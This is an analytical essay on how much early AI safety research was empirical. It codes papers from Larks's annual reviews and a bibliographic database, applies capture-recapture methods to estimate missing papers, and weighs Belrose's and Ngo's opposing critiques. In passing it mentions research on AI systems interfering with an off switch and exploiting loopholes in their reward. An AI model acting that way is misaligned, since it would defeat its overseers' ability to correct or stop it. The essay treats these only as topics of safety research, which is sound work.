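### Piecing together 2014 and 2015

According to *Timeline of AI safety*, people in the field began to put more effort into technical problems in 2014, although forecasting remained a focus. The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum opened that year. MIRI's research agenda from about the same time, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, sets out open problems in areas such as decision theory and logical uncertainty, and reports no experiments on trained models.

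*FLI XRisk Organizations*, an undated set of slides from the Future of Life Institute, lists FHI's research areas as existential risks, technology forecasting, applied epistemology (how to reason well about hard questions) and human enhancement. The sample papers include a roadmap for emulating a human brain on a computer, and none is about machine learning. But the slides name only one or two papers for each area they illustrate, so FHI could have had a machine learning paper that the slides omit.

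In 2015, Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to distribute for academic research. That year's programme recommended grants of about $7 million, some of them spread over several years. The grants paid computer scientists to work on safety in 2015, but most of their papers would have come out later. Larks had read more than 26 of the resulting papers by the end of 2016, and thought that much of the money had gone to shorter-term projects than donors might prefer.

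Larks's first bibliography has 67 items, eight of which date from October to December 2015, judging by their preprint numbers or the workshop where they appeared. Four of the eight are technical papers on subjects such as privacy in statistical learning. One is a MIRI paper on logical uncertainty, and another classifies the ways AI could become dangerous.

The other two are by Owain Evans of FHI and colleagues, who wrote programs that infer what people want from their choices. In one paper, they allowed for people being ignorant or inconsistent, and compared the program's conclusions with ordinary people's intuitions. That is close to an experiment on a learned model, so even this small sample from 2015 was not all theory.

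Nobody can calculate from this material what share of the work was empirical in either year, because no compiler applied an inclusion rule to everything published. Whether 2014 had any empirical work at all depends on the rule. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues released experiments on adversarial examples that December, but a rule based on motive would probably exclude those experiments.

### Coding the reviews of 2016 and 2017

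The strict and lenient rules can be applied to both of these reviews. The corpus here consists of the technical papers whose content Larks describes, except earlier work he mentions only for comparison. It excludes work on policy, ethics and forecasting, and unfinished forum posts. This gives 17 papers for 2016 and 20 for 2017.

| Year | Where Larks discusses them | Papers | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
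| 2016 | MIRI | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | FHI | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 2016 | Elsewhere | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **2016** | **Total** | **17** | **0 (0%)** | **3 (18%)** |
| 2017 | MIRI | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017 | CHAI | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2017 | FHI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2017 | AI Impacts | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2017 | Other parties | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| **2017** | **Total** | **20** | **5 (25%)** | **7 (35%)** |

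As with the 2021 entries, most of these codes rest on Larks's summaries, so the lenient column may miss some small supporting experiments.

The three lenient papers of 2016 are all borderline. Evans and colleagues' paper on ignorant and inconsistent people came out in December 2015 but falls within Larks's reporting year. Someone who treats its inference program as a learned model could code the paper as strict, which would raise the strict share to 6%. In the second paper, Jan Leike proposed a measure of how thoroughly a program has explored its surroundings and illustrated it with simple gambling problems. In the third, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mainly proved results about a robot that learns its goal from a person, but they also tested the idea in a small navigation task.

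The 2017 papers that meet the strict rule are much clearer cases. Three are the experiments by William Saunders, Paul Christiano, Kunal Menda and their colleagues. The other two are from DeepMind; one is about training a team of agents that share a single reward, and the other compares two ways of training a generative model. Larks said only that some of DeepMind's research seemed relevant. Without those two papers, the 2017 shares fall to 17% (3 of 18) under the strict rule and 28% (5 of 18) under the lenient one.

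It is tempting to conclude that empirical work took off in 2017. Suppose, though, that the five strict papers were scattered at random among all 37. The chance that all of them would land in 2017 is

(20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ÷ (37 × 36 × 35 × 34 × 33) ≈ 3.6%

If we drop the two DeepMind papers, the same calculation gives about 12%. The evidence for a rise depends a good deal on whether those two papers, which are about general machine learning, belong in the corpus. The calculation also doesn't account for changes in what Larks chose to read.

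Four of the five strict papers appear in his section on other parties, and the fifth comes from FHI, which had asked him not to review it. If he had covered only the named organisations, the strict share would have been 8% (1 of 13). He left out nearly all of the roughly 95 papers that took up the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. If 20 of those were experimental safety papers, adding them would raise the strict share to 63% (25 of 40).

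Staff numbers give some independent support for the low figure in 2016. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* puts MIRI's research staff at seven fellows at the end of that year. DeepMind probably had three to four full-time-equivalent safety researchers, most of whom had only just joined, and OpenAI and Google Brain had 0.5 to 1.5. MIRI's research staff was therefore at least as large as the three companies' safety staff combined. With so few safety researchers, and most of DeepMind's so new, the companies were likely to produce few experiments in 2016 and more in the years that followed. These estimates don't cover academics, most of whose funding came through the Future of Life Institute.

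### Landmark papers

Some well-known papers can be dated without a count. *Concrete Problems* (2016) described practical problems that machine learning researchers could run experiments on, such as how to stop a program from causing side effects or finding loopholes in its reward. The experiments on learning from human preferences followed in 2017.

In November 2017, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind released *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a paper introducing a set of small environments, each designed to expose a particular kind of unsafe behaviour, such as interfering with an off switch. They tested two standard learning algorithms, and neither dealt with the problems satisfactorily. The paper passes the strict rule but isn't in Larks's 2017 bibliography, probably because it came out only weeks before his review.

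Later years also have clear examples, such as Andreea Bobu and colleagues' 2018 work with a robotic arm. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model, on people's choices between pieces of text, and in 2020 another OpenAI team used the same approach to improve summaries. *Curve Circuits* and TruthfulQA followed in 2021. So every year from 2017 to 2021 had at least one strictly empirical safety paper, whatever share of the total such papers made up.

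### The figures year by year

In the table below, "published" means the compilers reported the total themselves, and "new count" means the figure comes from sorting the entries by the stated rule.

| Year | Source | Inclusion rule | Items | Strict | Lenient | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Agendas and publication lists | None | No total | Unknown | Unknown | – |
| 2015 | Larks's 2016 bibliography | Items dated October–December 2015 | 8 | Not coded | Not coded | New count |
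| 2016 | Larks's review | Technical papers he describes | 17 | 0 | 3 | New count |
| 2017 | Larks's review | Technical papers he describes | 20 | 5 | 7 | New count |
| 2018 | Newsletter, issues 27 and 28 | Items under technical alignment | 26 | Not coded | Not coded | New count |
| 2019 | Bibliographic database | Formal technical papers from safety organisations | 73 | Not recorded | Not recorded | Published |
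| 2020 | Bibliographic database | Formal technical papers from safety organisations | 50 | Not recorded | Not recorded | Published |
| 2020 | Larks's review, FHI only | Technical entries with his comments | 7 | 0 | 0 | New count |
| 2021 | Larks's review, seven FHI and eleven CHAI entries | Technical entries with his comments | 15 | 6 | 9 | New count |

Riedel and Deibel show their totals for 2016 to 2018 only as bars in a chart, though anyone could recover them from the downloadable snapshot.

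Larks commented on 23 FHI entries in 2020, mostly about strategy, policy and forecasting. The seven technical ones include Sam Clarke's analysis of how AI could lead to lasting harm, which is included for the same reason as Andrew Critch's scenarios in the 2021 sample. The closest to an experiment is a paper by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues on agents that learn their goals while they act. It consists mainly of theorems and proofs but ends with an extended gridworld example. Counting that example as a supporting experiment would make the lenient share 14% (1 of 7).

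Four of these seven papers have DeepMind co-authors, but all four are theoretical. An author's employer therefore doesn't reliably indicate a paper's method, even when the employer is best known for training large models.

The strict share in the table is 0% in 2016, 25% in 2017, 0% in 2020 and 40% in 2021, but these figures don't show a trend in the field because the samples cover different organisations. The 2020 sample comes from FHI alone, while the 2021 sample also includes CHAI, which supplied five of the six strict papers that year. FHI is the only organisation with technical papers in all four samples. Its strict counts are 0 of 4 in 2016, 1 of 1 in 2017, 0 of 7 in 2020 and 1 of 4 in 2021, which are too small to show a change in either direction.

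### Why did the database's total fall in 2020?

Riedel and Deibel expected their totals to rise each year and were surprised to find fewer technical papers for 2020 than for 2019. They could not explain the fall, and it made them reluctant to draw firm conclusions from any of their data. Subtracting some of their totals from others shows where the fall occurred. The last two rows assume that the totals with web content cover all organisations.

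| Technical safety research | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from safety organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Formal papers from everyone else (by subtraction) | 19 | 32 | +68% |
| All formal papers | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| All formal papers and web content | 125 | 161 | +29% |
| Web content alone (by subtraction) | 33 | 79 | +139% |

Only formal papers from safety organisations fell in number. The fall occurred at many of these organisations, including the four with the most technical papers (CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI), so an event at a single organisation can't explain it.

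Late reporting probably explains part of the fall. Riedel and Deibel posted their results on 22 December 2020. Some researchers would not yet have told their organisations about recent papers, and the reviews and bibliographies that Riedel and Deibel searched could not list work published after them. Late reporting would explain the whole fall only if they had missed 23 papers, almost a third of the 2019 total.

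But papers on governance and forecasting should have been just as slow to reach Riedel and Deibel, and their number did not fall. Papers from outside the safety organisations should have been even harder to find, since nobody was sending in lists of them, yet their number rose. Timing might explain some of the difference. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, met in December, just before Riedel and Deibel posted, and technical researchers are more likely than policy researchers to publish there. A later version of the database could test this, because it should include the papers that organisations reported late.

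The pandemic is a plausible cause because most of the fall was in conference papers, although conference papers on governance and related subjects increased during the pandemic. It may have done more harm to technical work, for instance by closing robotics laboratories, but Riedel and Deibel had no data on how people had spent the year.

A move to blog posts fits the totals better. If the last row of the table is right, web items more than doubled, and the increase of 46 is larger than the loss of 23 papers from the safety organisations. But Riedel and Deibel warned that they had collected posts very haphazardly and that a typical post contains less research than a typical paper. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the respondents said the Alignment Forum was their main place for sharing research, but that doesn't show that they switched from papers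 to posts in 2020.

Redating has the opposite effect, because moving preprints to the year of their formal publication adds older work to the latest year. All the MIRI work that Riedel and Deibel list for 2020, apart from blog posts, had appeared as preprints several years earlier, including *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Dating everything by first appearance could therefore make the fall look steeper. For example, if five of the 50 papers for 2020 had first appeared in 2019, moving them back would raise the 2019 total from 73 to 78 and lower the 2020 total from 50 to 45.

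Other records have similar problems with dates. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* mentions a paper on how a person can guide a learning program without knowing how it works. Larks discusses the same paper in his 2017 review, in the section on AI Impacts, because one of its authors worked there. Merging the two records without checking titles would count the paper twice, under different years and organisations.

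Formal papers can also appear long after the research began. In 2016 Larks criticised CSER for having no published research on its website. A year later, a CSER staff member explained that its first researcher had arrived only in autumn 2015 and that publications were just beginning to come through peer review. Even a complete list of formal papers for 2017 would partly reflect work done in 2015 and 2016.

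Late reporting and a growing preference for blog posts most likely caused the fall, but there is no way to tell how much each contributed. If it was mainly theorists who replaced formal papers with blog posts, the empirical share of formal papers would have risen in 2020 even if no one had run more experiments.

### A larger corpus with the same problem

A later project found a similar fall and traced it to missing data. *Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner, Smith, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2022), also called *Understanding AI alignment research*, analysed 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum. Forum posts increased rapidly, but the number of arXiv papers dropped after 2019. The collection of papers started from Riedel and Deibel's database, so the drop was not independent evidence that research had declined.

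They suspected they had missed recent papers, so they trained a program to find them. It learned to distinguish alignment papers from the non-alignment papers they cited, using only titles and abstracts. They then used it to score every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence category from 0 to 1 and added those that scored above 0.75. Including these papers turned the fall into a rapid rise.

This is good evidence that the original list was missing papers from the most recent years, but the size of the rise is less reliable. Suppose the program wrongly labels 1% of ordinary AI papers as alignment research. If the category grows from 5,000 papers a year to 10,000, the number of false matches grows from 50 to 100, even if the amount of alignment research stays the same. Kirchner and colleagues chose the cut-off after skimming papers and checking forum posts' scores, and they described it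 as a reasonable compromise between false matches and missed papers.

The rise in forum posts is also hard to interpret because some of the early growth came from researchers getting a new place to post when the Alignment Forum launched in 2018. Posts make up three-quarters of the 2,845 items, so they would strongly affect any count of experiments. If 40% of the papers but only 10% of the posts were experimental, the experimental share of the whole corpus would be about 17%.

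Kirchner and colleagues did not code papers by method. They used a language model to convert each title and abstract into a set of numbers, then had a standard algorithm sort similar items into five groups. After skimming the items, they gave the groups these names:

- agent alignment, about systems that act in an environment;
- alignment foundations, about basic concepts and formal theory;
- tool alignment, about systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models;
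- AI governance;
- value alignment, about learning and respecting human preferences.

Most of the work on alignment foundations appeared on the forum rather than arXiv, and a small number of people wrote an unusually large share of it. A count of formal papers alone will therefore miss a lot of theory. Kirchner and colleagues noted that any count of items is also biased towards questions that are easy to write about. A short conceptual post and a year-long experiment each count as one item.

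*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reports these groups but adds "Empirical" in brackets before "agent alignment". The total for that group can't be used as a count of experiments, because the paper's examples include assistance games, which are mathematical models of a machine helping a person whose goals it doesn't know. The examples for tool alignment, which doesn't have the label, include interpretability and adversarial training, where most of the work consists of experiments on trained models.

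### Research that no list could include

Better searching would not recover unpublished work. MIRI spent about $1.75 million in 2016 and $1.9 million in 2017. In 2017 it was aiming to spend $3.5 million in 2019, to pay for more researchers and a new engineering team, and by 2021 it was spending about $7.5 million. Its listed output in Larks's reviews fell from nine technical papers in 2016 to four entries of any kind in 2021. MIRI kept most of its later research private, so this fall does not mean that its staff were doing less.

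The missing work could shift the shares in either direction. Six of the 15 technical entries in the 2021 sample (40%) are strictly empirical. If we added ten private projects from MIRI, that share would fall to 24% if all ten were theoretical, or rise to 64% if all ten were experiments.

Companies' internal research is even harder to estimate, because there is no separate safety budget to base an estimate on. Staff at DeepMind or OpenAI could test a model for unsafe behaviour, fix what they found and never write it up. Failed experiments are especially likely to go unpublished. Larks praised Saunders and colleagues for admitting that their method would not scale, because researchers seldom published negative results. Theorists abandon failed proofs too, so the published record doesn't necessarily understate the share of research that was experimental. But the companies had far more engineers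 and computing power than the small institutes, so most of their unpublished work is probably experimental.

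## Can one list be used to check another?

Some papers appear in more than one of the records. For instance, the paper by David Lindner and colleagues on simulated robots is in both Larks's 2021 review and the newsletter. Because the compilers read one another's work and used it as a source, a large overlap would be weaker evidence that each of them had found most of the field than if they had worked separately.

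### How the records fed one another

Riedel and Deibel found many of their papers in existing reviews and bibliographies. Their sources include Larks's reviews going back to 2016 and Shah's spreadsheet of newsletter summaries, and they thanked Larks for his feedback. On the day they announced the database, Larks commented that they had also given him lists of papers he would probably have missed otherwise. Riedel and Deibel's sources also include his 2020 review, so the two records for that year are partly copies of each other.

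Shah told his readers about both projects. In issue 130 of the newsletter, *AN 130 a new AI x-risk podcast and reviews of the field*, he wrote that he looked forward to Larks's review every year and that it showed starkly how much work the newsletter didn't cover. He evidently did not add everything Larks had found to the newsletter. His own *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* is much closer to the newsletter. In it, he asked readers who thought an article sounded crazy to read at least the newsletter's summary before arguing about it. If a paper appears in both that review and the newsletter, Shah probably chose it twice.

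*AI Safety Papers*, a website that Ozzie Gooen built for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, is a search tool for Riedel and Deibel's database, with summaries from the newsletter attached, so it isn't an independent record. One early user searched it for OpenAI's post "AI and Compute" and concluded that the post wasn't there. That doesn't confirm Riedel and Deibel's judgement about the post, because the site has the same gaps as their database. The larger collection that Kirchner and colleagues analysed in 2022 also started from Riedel and Deibel's database.

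Larks and the database's compilers also consulted many of the same organisations. If an organisation forgot a paper, both records could easily omit it.

Copying between lists does no harm if the question is whether an experiment existed. Riedel and Deibel also did not accept everything they imported, so a paper they kept from one of Larks's reviews had satisfied two sets of judges, although only one had found it. Copying causes much more trouble when someone uses the overlap between lists to estimate how many papers are missing from both.

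### Estimating the missing papers

The usual method, capture–recapture, comes from counting animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, releases them and later catches some more. If a third of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a third of the population. For two lists of papers, the formula is

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists, *m* is the number of papers they share, and *N* is the estimated total.

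Suppose one list has 120 papers, another has 90, and they share 60. The first list contains two-thirds of the papers on the second (60 of 90), so it probably contains about two-thirds of the field. That implies a field of about 180 papers. The lists contain 150 different papers between them, so about 30 would be on neither list.

Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches*, applied the method to reports of randomised trials in *Diabetic Medicine*. They searched Medline for trials the journal published between January 1984 and October 1994, and separately searched the journal by hand. One search found 150 articles and the other 123, with 115 in common. Together the searches found 158 different articles out of an estimated 160, so they missed about two, with a 95% interval of zero to six.

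Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, report a similar result for a review of research on endometriosis. Two people looked through just over 8,000 papers, and found 177 and 265 relevant ones, 171 of them in common. Together they had 271, and Webster and Kemp estimated that they had missed between one and six. Their formula for the number missed is slightly different from the usual one:

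missed ≈ (*n*₁ − *m* + 1) × (*n*₂ − *m* + 1) ÷ *m*

For the invented lists of 120 and 90, this gives about 32, with a standard deviation of about 10.

The method suited Spoor and colleagues because they were looking for one type of article in one journal, and their two searches missed articles for different reasons. The person searching by hand overlooked some, while Medline had indexed others badly. Early alignment research had no equivalent journal. *Review of the usefulness of contacting other experts when conducting a literature search for systematic reviews* points out that hand searching usually depends on a specialist literature, which may not exist for new fields or those that cross boundaries, and tests asking experts instead. Compilers of alignment papers did much the same, which is one reason their lists depend on each other.

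### What copying does to the estimate

The formula works only if being on one list doesn't change a paper's chance of being on the other. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) studied what happens when organisations refer people to one another, as when a court sends a drug user for treatment. They compare this to setting aside some of the first catch of fish and adding them to the second, which doesn't help estimate how many fish are left in the water.

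If 30 of the 60 shared papers are on both lists only because one compiler copied them from the other, those 30 have to be removed from the copier's list before the formula is applied. The result therefore depends on which compiler did the copying.

| Who copied the 30 papers | First list without copies | Second list without copies | Shared without copies | Estimated total | Estimated missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
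| Nobody | 120 | 90 | 60 | 180 | 30 |
| Second compiler | 120 | 60 | 30 | 240 | 90 |
| Each copied 15 | 105 | 75 | 30 | About 263 | About 113 |
| First compiler | 90 | 90 | 30 | 270 | 120 |

If half the overlap was copied, the true number of missing papers is three or four times the original estimate of 30. A historian could correct for this if the records showed which papers were copied, but none of the tags that Riedel and Deibel describe shows where they found a paper, and Larks doesn't name the papers he got from them in his comment.

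An estimate can be wrong even when its margin of error is narrow. Jones and colleagues simulated 200,000 people and three lists, with 20% of the people on the first list and 30% of those on the second being referred to the third. When they treated the lists as independent, they estimated 154,400 people, with a 95% interval of 153,700 to 155,100 that allowed for chance but not for the referrals.

With three lists, a statistician can model some of the dependence between them, but the data may not show which model is right. Jones and colleagues tried this with 192,551 drug users in England who appeared on lists of people in treatment, under arrest or on probation. Four of their models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The choice of model also affects estimates for literature searches, though by less. *Regularization approaches in clinical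 biostatistics* describes work by Rücker and colleagues on two medical reviews. Two models gave estimates of 82 and 127 missing articles for one review, and 140 and 188 for the other.

### Famous papers and invisible ones

The estimate can be too low even if neither compiler copies from the other. Suppose a field has 100 well-known papers and 200 obscure ones. Two compilers who never communicate each find 80% of the well-known papers and 20% of the obscure ones.

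| | Papers in field | First list | Second list | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 100 | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| Obscure | 200 | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| Total | 300 | 120 | 120 | 72 |

The formula gives a total of 200 (120 × 120 ÷ 72), but there are 300 papers. The compilers have 168 different papers, so they would think they had missed 32 when they had missed 132.

If academics published another hundred robustness papers that neither compiler would ever list, *n*₁, *n*₂ and *m* would stay the same, and so would the estimate. Webster and Kemp warn that the method fails most dramatically when some papers are much harder to find than the rest, because both searchers will miss them and overestimate how complete their searches were. In early alignment research, many of the hard-to-find papers were probably experiments by people outside the safety organisations.

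Spoor and colleagues note that the estimate will instead be too high if a paper on one list is less likely than others to be on the second. Larks's interest in strategy and Shah's in general machine learning reduce the overlap between their lists, which raises the estimate. Comparing only technical safety papers would partly correct this, but copying and fame would still tend to make the estimate too low.

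### Could the overlap still give the right share?

Someone interested in the balance between experiments and theory, who may not need the total, could use the second list to estimate how well the first covers each kind of paper. Suppose the first list has 40 experimental papers and 80 others, so 33% are experimental. The second list has 30 experimental papers and 60 others, and the first list contains 15 of those 30 and 45 of those 60. Its coverage therefore seems to be 50% for experimental papers and 75% for the rest. Dividing the first list's counts by these rates gives 80 experimental papers and about 107 others, so the corrected experimental share is 43%.

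This correction is useful if the lists are independent. But suppose the second compiler copied ten of the 15 shared experimental papers from the first list, and no other papers. Without those ten, the second list has 20 experimental papers, five of which are on the first list. Coverage falls to 25%, the corrected count for the first list's 40 experimental papers becomes 160, and the experimental share rises from a minority to 60%.

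### A better check

The best way to avoid these problems is to draw the second list at random. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* that the standard estimate is then valid no matter how unrepresentative the first list is. They used this approach to estimate how many breast cancer patients in the Atlanta area had a recurrence. Hospitals had already reported some recurrences, and staff checked the medical records of a random sample of 200 patients for others.

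For alignment research, the equivalent of the patient register would be a large set of papers that nobody had selected for relevance to safety. It could combine the full proceedings of the main machine learning conferences with the complete publication pages of known authors. The author pages would pick up omissions like *Common Corruptions*, whose first author was already in the database. The proceedings would include papers by people none of the compilers had heard of.

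Suppose this set contains 4,000 papers, 100 of which are on the community's lists, and coders find that 40 of those 100 are empirical safety papers. A random sample of 400 from the whole set includes ten listed papers and 390 unlisted ones, and six of the unlisted ones are empirical safety papers. The sample covers a tenth of the 3,900 unlisted papers, so about 60 of them are estimated to be empirical safety papers. The estimated total is then 100, and the lists cover 40% of it. Because the estimate is based on only six papers, the true number of unlisted empirical safety papers could plausibly be from about 20 to 130.

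*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) sets out conditions for this kind of sample, and they are easier to meet with old papers than with patients. The first list should be closed before anyone draws the sample, as these lists are. Researchers should record negative results as well as positive ones. Very few of the people chosen should be unreachable, and few published papers are unavailable. The last condition, that the test makes no errors, is the hardest to meet because people disagree about which papers are safety research.

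Two coders should therefore apply a written inclusion rule to the sampled and listed papers, mixed together, without knowing which list, if any, each paper came from. Otherwise they might include a borderline paper because Larks had. Hiding authors' names and employers would also help, so that an organisation's reputation couldn't sway the coders.

Safety papers are so rare at general conferences that a simple random sample would waste a lot of effort. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counted only nine for 2019, so a one-in-ten sample would find about one on average. Coders could instead sample half of the papers whose abstracts contain words such as "reward", "safe" or "robust", and one in twenty of the rest. To estimate the total, they would count each safety paper found in the first group as two and each one found in the second as twenty.

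The set also has to include research published elsewhere. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, the 2026 database built by following citations, had nothing from *Distill*, the online journal that published the Circuits articles, until a reader asked about it. Omitting *Distill* leaves out experiments, while omitting forum posts would mostly leave out theory, so checking the overall balance of experiments and theory would also require a random sample of forum posts.

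Riedel and Deibel got poor returns from searching citations and authors' web pages. That is a good reason not to build a complete database this way, but it matters less for a sample, where finding nothing new is also informative. According to a reply in the LessWrong discussion of their post, bibliographic software can produce a full record of a paper in a click or two, and the laborious parts are dealing with authors and classifying papers. A check would not require corresponding with authors, and coders would classify only a few hundred papers, compared with more than 1,500 for the database. But the coders would need to know the machine learning literature, because Riedel said that following the right citations took technical expertise that he and Deibel lacked.

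## Do the counts show that empirical work was neglected?

Even a perfect count would settle only part of the argument about the early field, because its critics make different claims. Some say researchers spent too long on theory, while others say researchers turned to experiments too eagerly and gave up trying to understand intelligence.

### What the two sides say

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the machine learning researcher Nora Belrose argued against a moratorium on AI development, partly because she expected alignment research to stall if researchers could only test their ideas on models no more powerful than GPT-4. As evidence, she pointed to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. She wrote that researchers then had nothing remotely like a general intelligence to study, and that they spent their time on theory, philosophical arguments on the LessWrong forum, and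 occasionally toy experiments in reinforcement learning.

Belrose argued that engineers rarely get a complex system right at the first attempt, so they watch how it behaves, correct it and try again. People reasoning about an imaginary AI get no such feedback, so a plausible mistake can become orthodoxy. She thought the early theoretical work had achieved very little at best, and at worst had spread misleading ideas, such as the idea that AIs will rigidly maximise a utility function.

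She gave two main examples of failed research. One was MIRI's, which she said MIRI itself had admitted was a failure. If she meant MIRI's December 2020 announcement, the example is a poor one, because MIRI had hired engineers for the programmes it was winding down. The other was Stuart Russell's work on assistance games. On the Effective Altruism Forum, she wrote that people now widely regarded this work as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning. In the LessWrong version of *AI pause will likely backfire*, she claimed only that researchers were still pursuing such agendas but had not significantly integrated them into deep learning systems. That claim is easier to defend, but it is a weaker criticism, because research can be worthwhile before anyone uses it.

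Richard Ngo, who once wrote summaries for the Alignment Newsletter and later worked at OpenAI, makes nearly the opposite complaint in *What just happened?* He thinks the field began turning towards pragmatic, empirical work around the time OpenAI started, with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an early step. Paul Christiano made the main intellectual arguments for the change, writing about "prosaic" AGI, meaning human-level AI that people build without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Ngo accepts that events have borne out Christiano's prediction of prosaic AGI. But he objects that Christiano treated work on such systems as an alternative to understanding intelligence, when researchers might need that understanding to align the systems.

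Ngo also thinks that the experiments drifted away from the ideas meant to justify them. Around 2018, several researchers had proposals for supervising AI systems on tasks that are hard for people to judge. Christiano proposed combining many programs that safely imitate people into a more capable system that would still be safe. But the engineering he and his colleagues did was mostly on learning from human feedback, first in toy environments and then with language models. According to Ngo, their papers on language models differ very little from what a far-sighted person who cared only about making AI more capable would have written.

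Belrose's theoretical period lasts until 2020 and Ngo's practical turn starts about five years earlier, but both accounts could be roughly right. A few influential people at companies could have moved to experiments while most people writing on the forums continued with theory. Ngo mainly describes which ideas gained influence and Belrose describes how people spent their time, and a count of papers doesn't directly measure either.

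Belrose and Ngo are also using the past to argue about the present. Belrose wanted to show that a pause would do harm, and Ngo wants the field to hold its leaders to account. Ngo says he is now excited about agent foundations as a way of aligning neural networks.

### Were there no experiments?

Neither of them claims that no empirical work was done, which is the easiest version of the charge to refute. Even an incomplete list can refute it, because a single listed paper shows that some work existed. There is at least one strictly empirical safety paper for every year from 2017 to 2021.

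The same papers show that Belrose's description is too narrow. Andreea Bobu and colleagues ran a study with a robotic arm, and Daniel Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 on human feedback. Both studies came before GPT-3, and neither was a toy experiment in reinforcement learning. She could fairly reply that a robotic arm is nothing like a general intelligence and GPT-2 only faintly resembled one. Her claim about what researchers had available to study is therefore easier to defend than her summary of what they did.

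Showing that a particular year had no experiments is much harder. None of the 17 technical papers coded from Larks's review of 2016 meets the strict rule. But even if 16% of that year's technical papers had been experimental, a random sample of 17 would have contained no experimental papers about one time in twenty. Larks also did not choose papers at random.

Someone who shares Ngo's view might also refuse to count some of the experiments as safety research. Removing the 2017 paper on human preferences would lower that year's strict count from five to four. Excluding work of this kind would bring the record closer to Belrose's description, even though she and Ngo criticise the field for opposite reasons.

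### Were experiments only a small share?

To answer this from a list, someone needs to know how evenly the list covers the two kinds of work. If *E* and *T* are the numbers of empirical and theoretical papers listed, and *c*<sub>E</sub> and *c*<sub>T</sub> are the fractions of each kind that the list covers, then

true empirical share = (*E* ÷ *c*<sub>E</sub>) ÷ (*E* ÷ *c*<sub>E</sub> + *T* ÷ *c*<sub>T</sub>)

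The number of papers published is the number listed divided by the list's coverage. Suppose a list has 60 empirical papers and 40 theoretical ones. The coverage figures below are invented.

| Coverage of empirical papers | Coverage of theoretical papers | Empirical papers published | Theoretical papers published | True empirical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 120 | 50 | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 120 | 80 | 60% |
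| 80% | 40% | 75 | 100 | 43% |

The same list could come from a field in which experiments were a large majority or from one in which they were a minority.

Nobody knows the real coverage, but we can work out how uneven it would have to be to change the conclusion. Empirical papers are the majority of the field when *c*<sub>E</sub> ÷ *c*<sub>T</sub> is less than *E* ÷ *T*. The 2017 sample from Larks's review has five strictly empirical papers and 15 others, so empirical papers would have been the majority that year if he covered them less than a third as well as the rest. That is quite possible, given how many follow-ups to *Concrete Problems* he left out. The 2021 sample has six strictly empirical entries and nine others, so coverage less than two-thirds as good would be enough.

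The formula can't correct the 2016 sample. Because the list contains no empirical papers, the formula gives a share of zero however poor the coverage was.

The table below shows which way each record probably errs as a guide to technical research by people worried about transformative AI.

| Record | Its empirical share is probably | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Larks's reviews | Too low | He sampled large groups and companies lightly |
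| Newsletter in autumn 2018, counting summaries | Too high | Shah linked to agent foundations without summarising it |
| Newsletter by 2021 | Too low | Shah had become choosier about work not presented as alignment |
| Bibliographic database | Too high | It has some ordinary robustness papers and few forum posts |
| Broad academic searches | Too high | They pick up a lot of robustness research and miss the forums |
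| Organisations' publication lists | Uncertain | Private research is missing |

Riedel and Deibel left out most outside work on robustness, so the database's entry changes to "too low" for someone interested in every experiment that might help make AI safe, whatever its motive.

The largest gaps in Larks's reviews were probably in experimental work, so the strict share of 25% for 2017 is probably an underestimate for published technical papers. For all technical research, including forum posts, it could be too high or too low, because Larks also declined to credit posts that year, and they were mostly theoretical.

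Belrose and Ngo don't give figures for the share of work they think was empirical or the share they would have liked. So two people could accept that 40% of the technical work was empirical and still disagree about whether that was small.

### Were there too few, given the opportunities?

This is probably what most critics mean, but counts can't settle it, because that requires judging which experiments were possible, what they would have taught people, and what the researchers would otherwise have been doing.

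The usual defence is that the systems of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about advanced AI. Belrose's own account supports this, because if researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, they can hardly have neglected to study one. She may still be right that the theory went badly, but that would be a criticism of their conclusions rather than of their failure to run experiments.

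It was also natural to start with theory. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential risk from AI, people in the 2000s began to replace speculation with more rigorous reasoning that drew on decision theory and Bayesian probability. AI researchers in general were likewise moving towards treating AI systems as rational agents. This explains why agent foundations began with theory. It is a weaker excuse for people who were still neglecting neural networks in 2017, when deep learning had plainly become important.

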